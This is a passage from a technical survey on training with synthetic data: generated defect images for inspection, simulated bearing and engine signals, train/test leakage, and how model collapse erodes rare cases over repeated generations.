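Güğül and colleagues at the inspection-software company Relimetrics studied a case with even less data, a new product with four known scratches. They adapted a diffusion model to these four and used it to add scratches to 20 photographs of good parts, producing 150 images. The test set held 129 real images of scratches. Their main measure counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by as little as 1%, because small errors in a box around a thin scratch drastically reduce the overlap. It therefore measures whether the detector finds the scratch at all and is not comparable with the AP values above.

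| Training images | AP at 1% overlap | Precision at the software's default threshold | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 real, duplicated | 78.8% | 98.6% | 50.4% |
| 150 synthetic | 81.2% | 98.5% | 45.7% |
| Both, in equal parts | 83.3% | 93.3% | 64.3% |

Training on synthetic scratches alone gave a higher AP than training on the four real images, but a lower recall at the threshold the software would use. At that threshold, the synthetic-only model would have missed 70 of the 129 scratches, compared with 64 for the real-only model and 46 for the model trained on both. Some of this improvement comes from raising more alarms, since precision fell, but not all of it, because F1, which combines precision and recall, still rose from 76.5% to 80.9% at each model's best threshold.

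For the combined model, Güğül and colleagues repeated the four real images until they made up half of the training set, a share they found to work best in internal tests. Without this repetition, 97% of the images would have been synthetic. In terms of the estimate above, they lowered w from 0.97 to 0.5.

A second experiment covered the case where no real scratches from the new product were available for training. A detector trained on 150 real scratches from an older product reached an AP of 65.0% on the new one, and fine-tuning it on synthetic scratches raised this to 85.1%. Training on synthetic scratches alone gave 77.7%. This experiment had no baseline trained on real scratches from the new product, but the first experiment provides a rough one, because it used the same detector and nearly the same test images. In that experiment, training on four real scratches gave 78.8%. So 150 synthetic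 scratches were about as useful as four real ones, and the fine-tuned model did better mainly because it had also learned from 150 real scratches from the older product.

The data are private, and the company sells inspection software. Scratches are the only defect, and every test image contains one. The precision values are therefore weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a line where nearly all parts are good.

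### Production images and public benchmarks

Coulibaly and colleagues report testing a defect detector for gravure printing on images from a running production line. Three of the four researchers work for Plastima, a Moroccan printing company. The team wrote formulas for four defects: fisheyes, dark streaks, creases and misaligned colours. The streak formula, for example, multiplies the brightness at each point by 1 − A·P(x)·Π(y), where A is the streak's strength, P(x) fades to zero at both sides and Π(y) varies randomly along its length. They trained the detector on 7,533 synthetic images and report a precision of 85.6%, a recall of 78.3% and a mean AP50 of 80.9%.

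These numbers are hard to use because Coulibaly and colleagues do not report how many real images they tested or how the detector did on each of the four defects, and they did not train a detector on real defects for comparison. If most of the test images show streaks, which are easy to draw, the average would hide poor results on creases. The results section describes the test images as real, but the conclusion attributes the 80.9% to "the synthetic dataset". Even if the figure is correct, the detector missed more than a fifth of the defects.

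*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) combines 195 real photographs from a garment factory in Bangladesh with 1,000 variants that Google's Gemini generated from real defect images, and its 249 test images are all real. The real photographs used to generate the variants also have to stay out of the test set, or the detector will train on near-copies of the test defects.

Much research uses MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and textures, some with defects. In *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2025) compared simple defects, made by blending foreign textures into good images, with 300 defects from an image-editing model, which were more realistic. They measured AUROC (another name for ROC-AUC), on which guessing gives 50%. Training on the simple defects gave an average of 96.6%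 across nine objects, and training on the realistic ones gave 87.2%. There were far more simple defects, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. Training on simple defects first and realistic ones afterwards gave 98.7%, while the reverse order gave 77.4%.

The gain also depended on the object. AUROC rose from 93.9% to 99.5% on screws but fell from 97.8% to 97.1% on cables. Kang and colleagues did not train a model on real defects for comparison, so their results do not show how close synthetic defects come to real ones as training data.

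*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) compares training on synthetic defects with training on real ones. It suggests that results on MVTec AD overstate how well synthetic defects work. On the textures in MVTec AD, a classifier trained on simple synthetic defects scored 0.995, about the same as with 10% of the real defects (0.994). The team also photographed reusable transport boxes, using 1,929 images of good boxes and 1,156 of defective ones. Even the good boxes are worn and discoloured. On these images, the classifier scored 0.70 with synthetic defects and 0.88 with 10% of the real ones.

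To explain the difference, Wahyudi and colleagues looked at the features that a pretrained network computes from an image. They measured the average change d_real that a real defect causes in these features and the average change d_syn that a synthetic one causes, and then the angle between the two:

θ = arccos( d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖) ).

We can compare synthetic and real defects by the angle between the changes they cause in the features, where 0° means the changes have the same direction and 90° means they are unrelated. This angle was 42° for the textures, 65° for the objects and 73° for the boxes. Two halves of the real box defects differed by 23°, so sampling noise explains only part of the 73°. The classifier's score fell as the angle grew, but three groups are too few to show that the angle caused the drop.

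Unrealistic defects were much more useful for three methods that learn mainly what good boxes look like and use synthetic defects only to learn to detect deviations. These methods scored between 0.87 and 0.90 without any real defects. For them, a synthetic defect apparently only has to differ from a good surface. However, they do not identify the type of defect, which is needed to trace the cause on the shaver line.

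### Randomising and adapting

Domain randomisation aims to close the synthetic-to-real gap by varying everything that should not affect the answer. The developer renders the same scratch under many lamps, on many textures and from many angles, including unrealistic ones. The aim is for conditions on the real production line to fall within the range. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that in several studies adding variation helped more than adding realism. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) argues that fewer images with better coverage, or a little real data for calibration, may help more than a larger number of renderings.

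In *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022), a detector for industrial parts trained only on randomised renderings reached a mean AP50 of 86.3% on 190 real images. In a one-shot test, which usually means one real example per class, it reached 97.4%. The detector had to find whole parts, whose exact shape is known from the design file. Cracks have no design file, so these scores probably overstate how well randomisation would work for detecting defects.

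Randomisation cannot cover a variation that the developer did not think of. If no rendering shows an oil film on the metal, widening the range of lamp angles will not prepare the model for oil. Randomisation also does not correct the physics of a defect. If a crack is rendered with the wrong shape, the model will learn that shape however much the lighting varies.

Domain adaptation makes synthetic data resemble unlabelled images of the real line. One way is to translate the synthetic images with a network that makes renderings look like photographs. Camaro Nogues, Huie and Dasgupta (2018), in *Object Detection using Domain Randomization and Generative Adversarial Refinement of Synthetic Images*, trained such a network using a few hundred unlabelled photographs. A detector trained on both the original and the translated renderings reached a mean AP above 0.95 on electrical parts. Translation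 carries an extra risk for defects, because a network that has mostly seen clean parts may remove a faint scratch from an image that is still labelled "scratch".

The other way is to adapt the features inside the detector. A second network is trained to classify images as real or synthetic from these features, while the detector is trained to produce features that make this classification fail. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that this has brought only limited gains in object detection, because objects fill a small part of the image and the background dominates the comparison. Most surface defects fill an even smaller part of the image.

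Feature matching can do harm when the class frequencies differ. Suppose half of the synthetic images show a defect, but only one in a thousand real parts has one. If the features of both sets had the same distribution, a classifier that flags half of the synthetic images would also flag half of the real parts, and nearly all of those alarms would be false. The developer can avoid this by matching only good synthetic parts with good real ones, which are easy to collect. This corrects differences in background and lighting, but the developer still needs real defects to check whether the synthetic ones look right.

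## Simulated and generated sensor signals for fault detection

An inspector can often tell when a generated image of a scratch looks wrong, but hardly anyone can tell from a vibration plot whether the signal came from a real bearing. Developers of machine-monitoring systems therefore need to know how the fault signals were made and which kinds of variation they leave out.

### Where the fault signals come from

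The most direct method is to damage a good bearing on purpose. Engineers at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) did this for the most widely used benchmark in bearing research, using electric sparks to machine pits 0.18 to 0.71 mm wide into an inner ring, an outer ring or a ball. They ran the bearings on a motor at four loads from 0 to 3 horsepower and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each. The signals are real, but the machined pits lack the roughened surface and debris that usually surround a worn spot. The sensors are always in the same two places, and no recording contains two faults.

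Because machined damage has no wear history, models trained on it can do poorly on bearings that wore out in use. Vieira and colleagues excluded the bearings with machined damage in the Paderborn collection from their tests because its creators had found this problem. Some collections also have limited coverage. Only three Paderborn bearings have damage to both rings, and a University of Ottawa collection covers a single load and speed.

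A physics simulation uses a bearing's geometry, load and speed to calculate the shock when a ball rolls over a pit. The developer can easily choose any load or speed and combine faults. Modelling how the vibration travels to the sensor is much harder, because it depends on the particular housing, its bolts and neighbouring machines. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their simulated signals differ systematically from real recordings in both background noise and envelope (the outline of the vibration as it grows and fades).

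A digital twin is a simulation that engineers update with measurements from a particular machine, though researchers often use the term for any detailed simulation. *Bi-directional digital twin prototype anchoring with multi-periodicity learning for few-shot fault diagnosis* (2026) describes a twin of an electric motor. Three types of fault raised the simulated current by an average of 73.5, 8.9 and 53.8 decibels above that of a healthy motor at the frequencies where theory predicts a change. This shows that the simulated faults appear at the right frequencies, but not that they have the right strength, and the simulated currents still differed somewhat from the measured ones. Moving a sensor can also make a twin less accurate. According to *VeV* (2026), engineers may then have to rebuild or recalibrate the model, which can take as much work as the synthetic data save.

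*Simulation-driven Deep Classification of Bearing Faults from Raw Vibration Data* avoids part of the problem by adding simulated fault signals to recordings of a healthy machine, so the background noise is real. The method draws the properties of each fault from a range instead of fixing them. Its classifiers worked on real bearings at low and high speed, including three that ran until they failed. However, the method still simulates how the housing changes each shock.

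Generative models learn from recordings and need no physical formula. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces signals from random numbers, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve through this competition. *An Advanced Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Limited Data* (2025) adds the desired fault label as an input to such a network and reports that the generated signals improved diagnosis more than the other methods it tested. Diffusion models can also produce vibration signals for rare faults. *Manifold-Aware Diffusion-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Noise-Robust Biosignal Representation* (2025) points out that diffusion can take about 1,000 steps per signal and may introduce artefacts into the classifier's training data.

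A generator has no information about conditions missing from its training recordings. If every inner-ring fault was recorded at 1,750 revolutions per minute with the sensor on top of the housing, the generator has no basis for simulating the same fault at 900 revolutions per minute or with the sensor on the side. It also has no basis for simulating how two faults interact if they were only recorded separately.

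### A matching spectrum with the fault missing

A generated signal can lack the fault it is meant to contain and still pass the obvious check of comparing its spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency, with that of real signals.

Suppose that a housing rings at 3,000 Hz and a ball hits a pit 100 times a second. In simplified form, the vibration is a 3,000 Hz tone that grows and fades 100 times a second:

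x(t) = (1 + 0.5 cos(2π·100t)) · cos(2π·3000t).

Its amplitude swings between 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this signal is the sum of three steady tones:

x(t) = cos(2π·3000t) + 0.25 cos(2π·3100t) + 0.25 cos(2π·2900t).

Now suppose a generator produces the same three tones but reverses the sign of the last one:

y(t) = cos(2π·3000t) + 0.25 cos(2π·3100t) − 0.25 cos(2π·2900t).

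The spectrum records only the strength of each tone, so it is identical for x and y. But the amplitude of y is √(1 + 0.25 sin²(2π·100t)), which stays between 1 and 1.12, so y has only a faint ripple at 200 Hz instead of the strong pulse 100 times a second. Averaging the spectra of many generated signals does not reveal the error, because none of those spectra contains the timing of the tones relative to each other.

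Engineers can detect the difference with envelope analysis, which extracts the outline of the vibration and computes the spectrum of that outline. This spectrum has a large peak at 100 Hz for x and no peak there for y. The outline also helps to locate the fault. A pit in a rotating inner ring passes through the loaded side of the bearing once per turn, so its shocks grow and shrink with the shaft's rotation. Shocks from a pit in a fixed outer ring do not vary this way under a steady load. A generator could therefore reproduce the average rate of the shocks but lose the variation in strength that helps identify the damaged ring.

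Results on real bearings suggest that these details matter, at least on some machines. Vieira and colleagues trained the same network on three versions of the signals from naturally worn Paderborn bearings and tested it on bearings left out of training. Its ROC-AUC, averaged over the fault types, was 79.6% with envelope spectra, 63.9% with ordinary spectra and 55.1% with the raw signals (guessing gives 50%). But on the Ottawa bearings, ordinary spectra did slightly better than envelope spectra (93.1% against 89.9%).

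### The same bearings in training and testing

Leakage, an overlap between training and test data, causes much of the published work on bearings to overstate how well models perform. Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments. If they assign these to training and test sets at random, parts of the same recording end up in both. Splitting by load does not solve the problem, because each bearing was recorded at every load. A model can then recognise an individual bearing by its mounting or the exact shape of its pit, and memorise which fault it has.

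To measure the effect on the CWRU data, Vieira and colleagues trained networks on just three recordings each, one for every fault type, all at the same load and pit size. They then kept each network fixed and changed only the test set. On the same bearings at other loads, the average ROC-AUC was between 99.8% and 100%, depending on the version of the signal. On other bearings it was only 63% to 64%. (The other bearings also had pits of a different size, which may account for part of the drop.)

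The score also dropped sharply on the Paderborn data. With raw signals, it was 86.9% on the training bearings under a new operating condition and 54.3% on new bearings. On the Ottawa data it fell only from 90.2% to 87.3%, but the training set covered 12 bearings, and in the test set only the severe faults came from those bearings.

These scores are not accuracies, but *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) cites an earlier experiment on the CWRU data in which the accuracy of Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, fell from 85.8% with a random split to 69.5% with a split by bearing. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because the healthy recordings come from a single pair of bearings, which appeared in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues avoid this overlap by taking the healthy training signals from one end of the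 motor and the healthy test signals from the other. They also cite four studies, not all on these data, in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% with a stricter split. That split also left fewer bearings for training, so keeping the network fixed gives clearer evidence.

Leakage can push a score above the highest accuracy possible on new bearings. In an artificial example, Vieira and colleagues gave each of 48 bearings three weak signs of its condition and one strong sign of its identity. No classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings, but one trained on data from the test bearings scored higher.

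The problem persists. One check of 18 papers from 2025 found that eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores above 97%.

How the data is split also affects which model looks best. With a proper split of the CWRU data and more bearings for training, a random forest using hand-designed measurements reached an average ROC-AUC of 85.1%, compared with 74.5% for the best neural network. Even the random forest would be hard to use in a plant, because to catch 90% of outer-ring faults it would raise false alarms on about 42% of the signals without such a fault.

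As with generated images, developers have to keep data from the test bearings out of the generator's training data, because the generator may copy those bearings' peculiarities. They also have to keep it out of the measurements they use to adjust a digital twin.

Generating more signals from the same bearings also does not replace recording additional bearings. In experiments by Vieira and colleagues, networks scored higher when trained on more bearings, even with the same total number of examples.

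### From simulated bearings to real machines

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on simulated faults helps on machines that the simulation was not built for. They first used simulated faults to train an encoder, a network that turns a vibration signal into a list of features. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to shift and rescale the features of simulated signals until they resembled those of real signals. Finally, they trained the encoder further on a mixture of simulated signals and real ones from XJTU-SY, a set of recordings from bearings run until they failed.

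For the transfer test, they froze the encoder and trained only a simple linear classifier on signals from each new machine. The machines were the CWRU motor and their own rig, which has a slewing bearing (the kind on which a crane turns) running at 5 to 20 revolutions per minute. The baseline used an encoder with random weights, so it learned only from the new machine's data.

| Encoder | Accuracy on CWRU | Accuracy on slewing bearing |
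|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 89.1% | 74.4% |
| Trained on simulated faults | 86.1% | 78.0% |
| After aligning simulated with real features | 85.5% | 77.8% |
| After further training on real and simulated signals | 92.8% | 79.7% |

Training on simulated faults lowered accuracy by 3 points on one machine and raised it by 3.6 on the other. Aligning the features did not help on either. The final encoder performed best on both, but it was also trained on real faults from XJTU-SY. It is unclear how much the simulation contributed, because there was no comparison with an encoder trained only on those real faults. Wang and colleagues also report results from only one random seed, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

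The paper does not state whether the data was split by bearing, which makes the CWRU results hard to trust. The final model recognised every healthy CWRU signal, which would be unsurprising if signals from the only healthy pair of bearings were in both the training and test data. The test also does not represent a plant with no recorded faults, because the linear classifier needed labelled faults from each new machine.

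On XJTU-SY itself, accuracy was 81.7% when 10% of the fault signals in training were real and 90.7% when 70% were. This experiment also did not include a model trained on the same real faults alone. With 10% real faults, the model correctly classified 92.3% of healthy signals but only 72.8% of inner-ring faults and 69.0% of ball faults, and it classified many of the missed faults as healthy.

Wang and colleagues attribute these misses to the shortage of real faults. But all the healthy signals in training were real and 90% of the fault signals were simulated, so the model may also have learned to detect traces of the simulator, as a detector can with generated scratches. Aligning the features may have removed some of these traces. Adding simulated healthy signals to the training set would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues leave them out to keep the healthy class realistic.

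### What simulated engines can show

*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* describes how NASA's C-MAPSS engine data was generated. A thermodynamic model calculates sensor readings from the efficiency and airflow of parts of the engine. The simulation makes both decline exponentially, starting from a random level of wear and at a random rate below a fixed limit. This decline represents an "otherwise unspecified fault" rather than a particular defect, such as a crack or worn seal.

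The four C-MAPSS subsets contain 709 training engines that last between 128 and 543 cycles, according to *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026). The data contain one snapshot of the sensors per cycle. The test engines come from the same simulation as the training engines, so a model can score well by recovering the imposed pattern of decline from noisy readings and extending it to the point of failure, even if real engines do not follow that pattern.

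A newer version, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flight profiles and simulates complete flights, but still imposes the damage by a formula. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, give the formula for its phase of abnormal wear, ignoring noise, as

D(t) = exp(at^b) − 1,

where D is the damage after t cycles, a lies between 0.001 and 0.003, and b between 1.4 and 1.6. With a = 0.002, b = 1.5 and failure after 46 cycles, damage halfway through is about 28% of its final value. A real engine may wear slowly for years, recover some performance when mechanics clean or repair it, or suddenly lose performance when it swallows a bird. Training on smooth curves gives a model no examples of such changes.

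Even on simulated engines, the part of the flight used can change which model has the lower error. Cheng and Miao compared two networks, TSMixer and TCN, on nine N-CMAPSS subsets. TSMixer had the lower average error when they used only the cruising part of each flight (3.46 cycles against 3.89), but TCN's was very slightly lower when they used complete flights (2.95 against 3.00). They selected the best test result from each training run, so all four errors are probably too low.

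Researchers also commonly cap the remaining-life target at a fixed value, often 125 cycles for C-MAPSS. A prediction of 125 then counts as perfect for an engine that has 200 cycles left. The cap focuses training on the period when wear is visible. However, errors calculated with different caps are not comparable, and a maintenance planner may need the longer forecast.

C-MAPSS is still useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions. To show that a model trained on it works on real engines, researchers would need to test it on some whose time of failure is known. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. They would need real failure records, and researchers turned to the simulation because those records are scarce.

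## How repeated training on generated data loses rare cases

When developers train each new generator on the previous one's output, a rare case missing from that output usually stays lost unless someone adds real data that contain it. NASA's engine simulation cannot undergo model collapse because no model's output is fed back into it.

### The loop and its three errors

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, give a general description of the loop. In generation i, a developer trains a model on data from a distribution p_i, and the model learns an approximation of it, p_θ. The next training set comes from the mixture

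p_(i+1) = α·p_θ + β·p_i + γ·p_0,

where p_0 is the distribution of the original real data. The shares add up to 1: α is the share of newly generated data, β the share that comes from the current generation's distribution, and γ the share of original data.

Their mathematics covers the case α = 1, in which the developer discards all earlier data and trains only on the latest model's output. Researchers call this replacement. Keeping the earlier data or collecting fresh real data can change the outcome considerably. (The article originally gave the condition as α = γ = 0, which would mean that no generated data ever enter the training set. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, changed it to β = γ = 0, which did not affect the results.)

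Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three sources of error. The main one is statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples. Any finite sample can miss a rare case by chance, and the risk disappears only as the sample size approaches infinity.

Functional expressivity error occurs when the model cannot represent the data. Suppose the pits in a bearing are either small or large, and a developer fits a single bell curve to their widths. Many of the generated pits will have a medium width that hardly any real pit has. If there were no other errors, this error would occur only in the first generation, because the next model would be trained on data that does follow a bell curve.

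Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can produce a poor fit even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The three errors also interact. A more flexible model can represent the data better, but it can also learn chance patterns in a small sample and reproduce them in the data it generates.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. A team that checks only typical outputs will probably miss the early stage, because those change last.

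### A defect that disappears by chance

Suppose that 1% of parts have a certain defect and a developer photographs 200 parts. A generator learns from these photos and produces 200 new images, from which the next generator learns, and so on. Each generator learns the share of defective parts in its sample exactly, so finite samples are the only source of error.

The real sample contains no defective part with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. In that case the first generator never sees the defect, and no later generation can recover it. If the sample contains two defective parts, the generator produces the defect with probability 2/200, and the next sample can miss it in the same way. With X_t for the number of defective parts in sample t, the whole process is

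X_(t+1) ~ Binomial(200, X_t/200).

The share of runs in which the defect is missing grows quickly:

| Generations after the real sample | Runs without the defect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 84% |

The expected share of defective parts nevertheless stays at 1% in every generation, because the average of X_(t+1), given X_t, is 200 · X_t/200 = X_t. After five generations, 58% of runs have lost the defect, but its share in the other 42% has risen to 2.4% on average, which keeps the average across all runs at 1%.

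*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the data in every run eventually contain either no defective parts or only defective parts, and then stay that way. The probability of ending with only defective parts equals their starting share. In this example, the defect therefore disappears in 99% of runs and takes over the entire data set in 1%, so the average share across runs is still 1%. That average would not reveal that a plant, which has only one run, will probably lose the defect from its data.

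Suresh and colleagues also calculate how long a rare case lasts. If it appears λ times in the original data, the probability that it still exists after k generations is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k).

Survival time is thus roughly proportional to the number of original examples. With 200 images per generation, a defect with two images in the real sample disappears from half of the runs after about five generations. With 20 such images, it takes about 60 generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that language models may need a very large number of rounds to forget fairly frequent words. That is reassuring for words with thousands of examples, but less so for inspection, where a defect may have only a handful. A plant with ten different defects, each at 1%, would lose about six of them on average within five generations.

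Developers can prevent this for known defects by setting a fixed number of images per class, as the shaver team did with 500 for each type. Unusual forms within a class can still disappear in the same way.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, extend the argument to data with very many kinds of cases. They assume that the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to i^(−β), a pattern known from word frequencies. A sample of T_0 examples then covers the most common kinds down to a rank of roughly

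k ≈ T_0^(1/β).

With β = 1.5, a sample of 100,000 examples covers on the order of 2,000 kinds. Covering ten times as many kinds requires about 32 times the data.

They then consider a very simple model that answers correctly only for kinds it has seen in training. If each generation draws T_0 examples and the final model trains on T, its error after n generations is, up to constant factors,

T^(−c) + n·T_0^(−c), with c = 1 − 1/β.

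The first term shrinks as the final training set grows, but the second does not depend on the size of that set, because it reflects the kinds lost in earlier generations. The second term also rises in proportion to n. Generating more data in the last round therefore eventually stops helping.

### A spread that shrinks and a mean that drifts

Measurements such as the width of a pit can lose their extremes even though no class disappears. Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to n widths by calculating their mean and variance, draws n new widths from the curve, and repeats this with replacement. Suresh and colleagues give the exact process, in which the mean μ and variance σ² change as follows:

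μ_(t+1) ~ N(μ_t, σ_t²/n),

σ²_(t+1) = σ_t² · χ²_(n−1)/(n−1).

The mean takes a random step with variance σ_t²/n. The variance σ_t² is multiplied by χ²_(n−1)/(n − 1), a random factor that averages 1, where χ²_(n−1) is a chi-squared random variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sample size, the variance in this loop tends to zero with probability 1. Under the same condition, they prove that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance, grows without limit.

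The variance tends to shrink because each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and even though these factors average 1, falls outweigh rises of the same percentage. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original. With n samples per generation, the logarithm of the variance changes by about −1/(n − 1) per generation on average. For n = 100, the typical variance after 100 generations is about e^(−1.01), or 36% of its starting value. About two thirds of runs end between 9% and 150%. The average over all runs stays at 100% because a few runs end up with a very large variance.

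After 100 generations with n = 100, the standard deviation is typically still 60% of its starting value. Suresh and colleagues' summary, that it falls to zero at roughly n generations, therefore overstates the speed of the decline if taken literally.

Even this much shrinkage makes extreme cases much rarer. Suppose the widths of real pits are normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 mm and a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, so about one pit in 44 is wider than 0.60 mm. If the standard deviation falls to 0.06 mm and the mean stays the same, only about one generated pit in 2,300 is that wide. A training set of a few thousand generated pits would contain only one or two of them.

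The drift of the mean can change this result. Each step adds σ²/n to the mean's variance on average, so after t generations the variance is tσ²/n. With n = 100 and t = 100, this equals σ², so a typical drift is one original standard deviation. In the example, an upward drift of 0.10 mm would raise the share of pits wider than 0.60 mm to nearly 5%, above their true share. Pits narrower than 0.20 mm, originally just as common, would practically disappear.

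Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, obtain the same rate of drift when they hold the variance of the data fixed. Larger samples slow the drift. If each generated data set is twice as large as the one before, the variance of the mean never exceeds 2/n times the original variance. But the tenth generated data set must then be 1,024 times as large as the original.

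### Why the distance grows without limit

It is easy to read the growing distance in the theorem of Shumailov and colleagues as a measure of lost rare cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that this is wrong. For two bell curves, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is

(μ_t − μ_0)² + (σ_t − σ_0)².

If the spread shrinks to zero, the second term becomes σ_0², which is a finite number. Only the first term can grow without limit, and its average does so because of the drift. The tail does disappear, but the growing distance comes from the wandering mean. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the second term tends to zero, which is incorrect, but their conclusion only requires it to stay bounded.)

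The unlimited growth also applies only to the average over many runs. Within a single run, the mean moves in smaller steps as the spread shrinks, so it settles at a constant value. Suresh and colleagues show this in 25 simulated runs with n = 100, where the spread always tends to zero and the means settle at different values. The first step has a variance of 1% of the original σ², and the variance of later steps typically shrinks by about 1% per generation, so the variances add up to about σ². A typical run therefore ends with nearly identical measurements whose mean is off by about one original standard deviation. The average grows without limit because of the few runs in which the spread first increases.

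Xu and colleagues find a similar contrast when the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. The average squared error of the estimated variance is

((1 + 2/n)^T − 1)·σ⁴

after T generations. With n = 100 and T = 100, this is 6.2σ⁴ and rising, yet the probability that the estimated variance is close to zero tends to 1. For a company that runs a single loop, the typical run is the better guide.

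A narrow range of generated data also affects other models trained on them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, calculate this for linear regression, which could for example predict wear from load. With a single input and T training examples, the error that comes from imperfect training is

(s²/(T − 2)) · (V_real/V_train),

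where s² is the variance of the noise in the measured wear, V_real is the variance of the load in use, and V_train is its variance in training. If V_train has shrunk to 36% of V_real, this error is 2.8 times as high. The calculation assumes that wear really does rise in a straight line. If it rises faster at high loads, a model that has only seen medium loads can be much further off.

### Settings that cut the tail at once

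The examples so far assume that a generator samples its learned distribution without bias. But developers often bias it toward likely outputs because these tend to look better. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that this can remove much of the distribution's tail in a single generation.

One such setting is the temperature τ. A language model gives every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) a score z_i and chooses each token with probability proportional to e^(z_i/τ). At τ = 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. A temperature below 1 raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ, which further favours the more likely one.

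If a generator has learned to choose between "good" and "defective" at odds of 99:1, sampling at temperature τ = 0.9 changes the odds to 99^(1/0.9), or about 165:1, so the share of defective parts falls from 1% to 0.6%. If each generation learns its data perfectly and samples at the same temperature, the share after five generations is about 0.04%. Larger samples would not prevent this loss, because the expected share itself falls.

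When there are many kinds of cases, the probability i^(−β) becomes i^(−β/τ). With β = 1.5 and τ = 0.9, the 1,000th most common kind becomes about a third as frequent relative to the most common one. (Dohmatob and colleagues attribute this narrowing to temperatures above 1, but their own formula gives it for temperatures below 1.)

Other settings cut the tail off completely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely options. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the generator in the example would keep only "good", which has a probability of 99%, so every run would lose the defect after one generation. In a language model, the cut applies to each token separately, so a maintenance report about a rare fault can turn into one about a common fault at the first unusual word. Image generators have comparable settings,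 such as guidance in diffusion models, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but tends to reduce their variety.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They split a collection of Wikipedia articles into about 2.2 million sequences of 128 tokens. The model received the first 96 tokens of each sequence and generated the other 32, using a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.9. They fine-tuned the next model on the generated tokens and repeated the procedure.

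The first generated data set was still useful, though less so than the original, and the second was much less useful. Mixing in 2% of the original data at every stage reduced the damage considerably. The damage can't all be attributed to the truncation settings, because finite samples and imperfect fine-tuning also contributed. Every generation started from 96 tokens of real text, and a loop in which the model also wrote its own prompts could well do worse.

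In another experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small network on 300 million examples to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large and rare divisors were missing from its answers. New networks trained only on these answers failed to learn some divisors that networks trained on correct answers had learned. The demonstration is fairly clean because every question has exactly one correct answer, so a missing divisor is clearly an error rather than a difference in style.

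### The OPT-125m experiment

The best-known experiment on model collapse in language models is now mainly of historical interest because the model was so small. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. They fine-tuned the next generation of the model on these continuations, which made up a data set the same size as the original. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

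Their measure was perplexity on real test text, calculated as

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 34 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced this to 34 on average.

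When generated text replaced the real text, with five passes over the data in each generation, later models did worse than the first model, which was trained on real text, but still much better than the model before fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous and fits poorly with the first model's perplexity of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from the plots in an earlier version of the paper, report that perplexity rose and then fell back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which would be about 38 to 51 from a start of 34.

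Later generations of the model produced more and more sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, as expected when the tail shrinks. They also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Rare but real text became scarcer, while a new tail of errors appeared. In the published example, the first model continues a prompt about the builders of medieval churches with dubious facts about church architecture, and the ninth generation lists jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this experiment does not count as collapse under several common definitions, because the perplexity levelled off.

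In a second version, each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this to the original data, but this version also used ten passes over the training data instead of five, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the original data.

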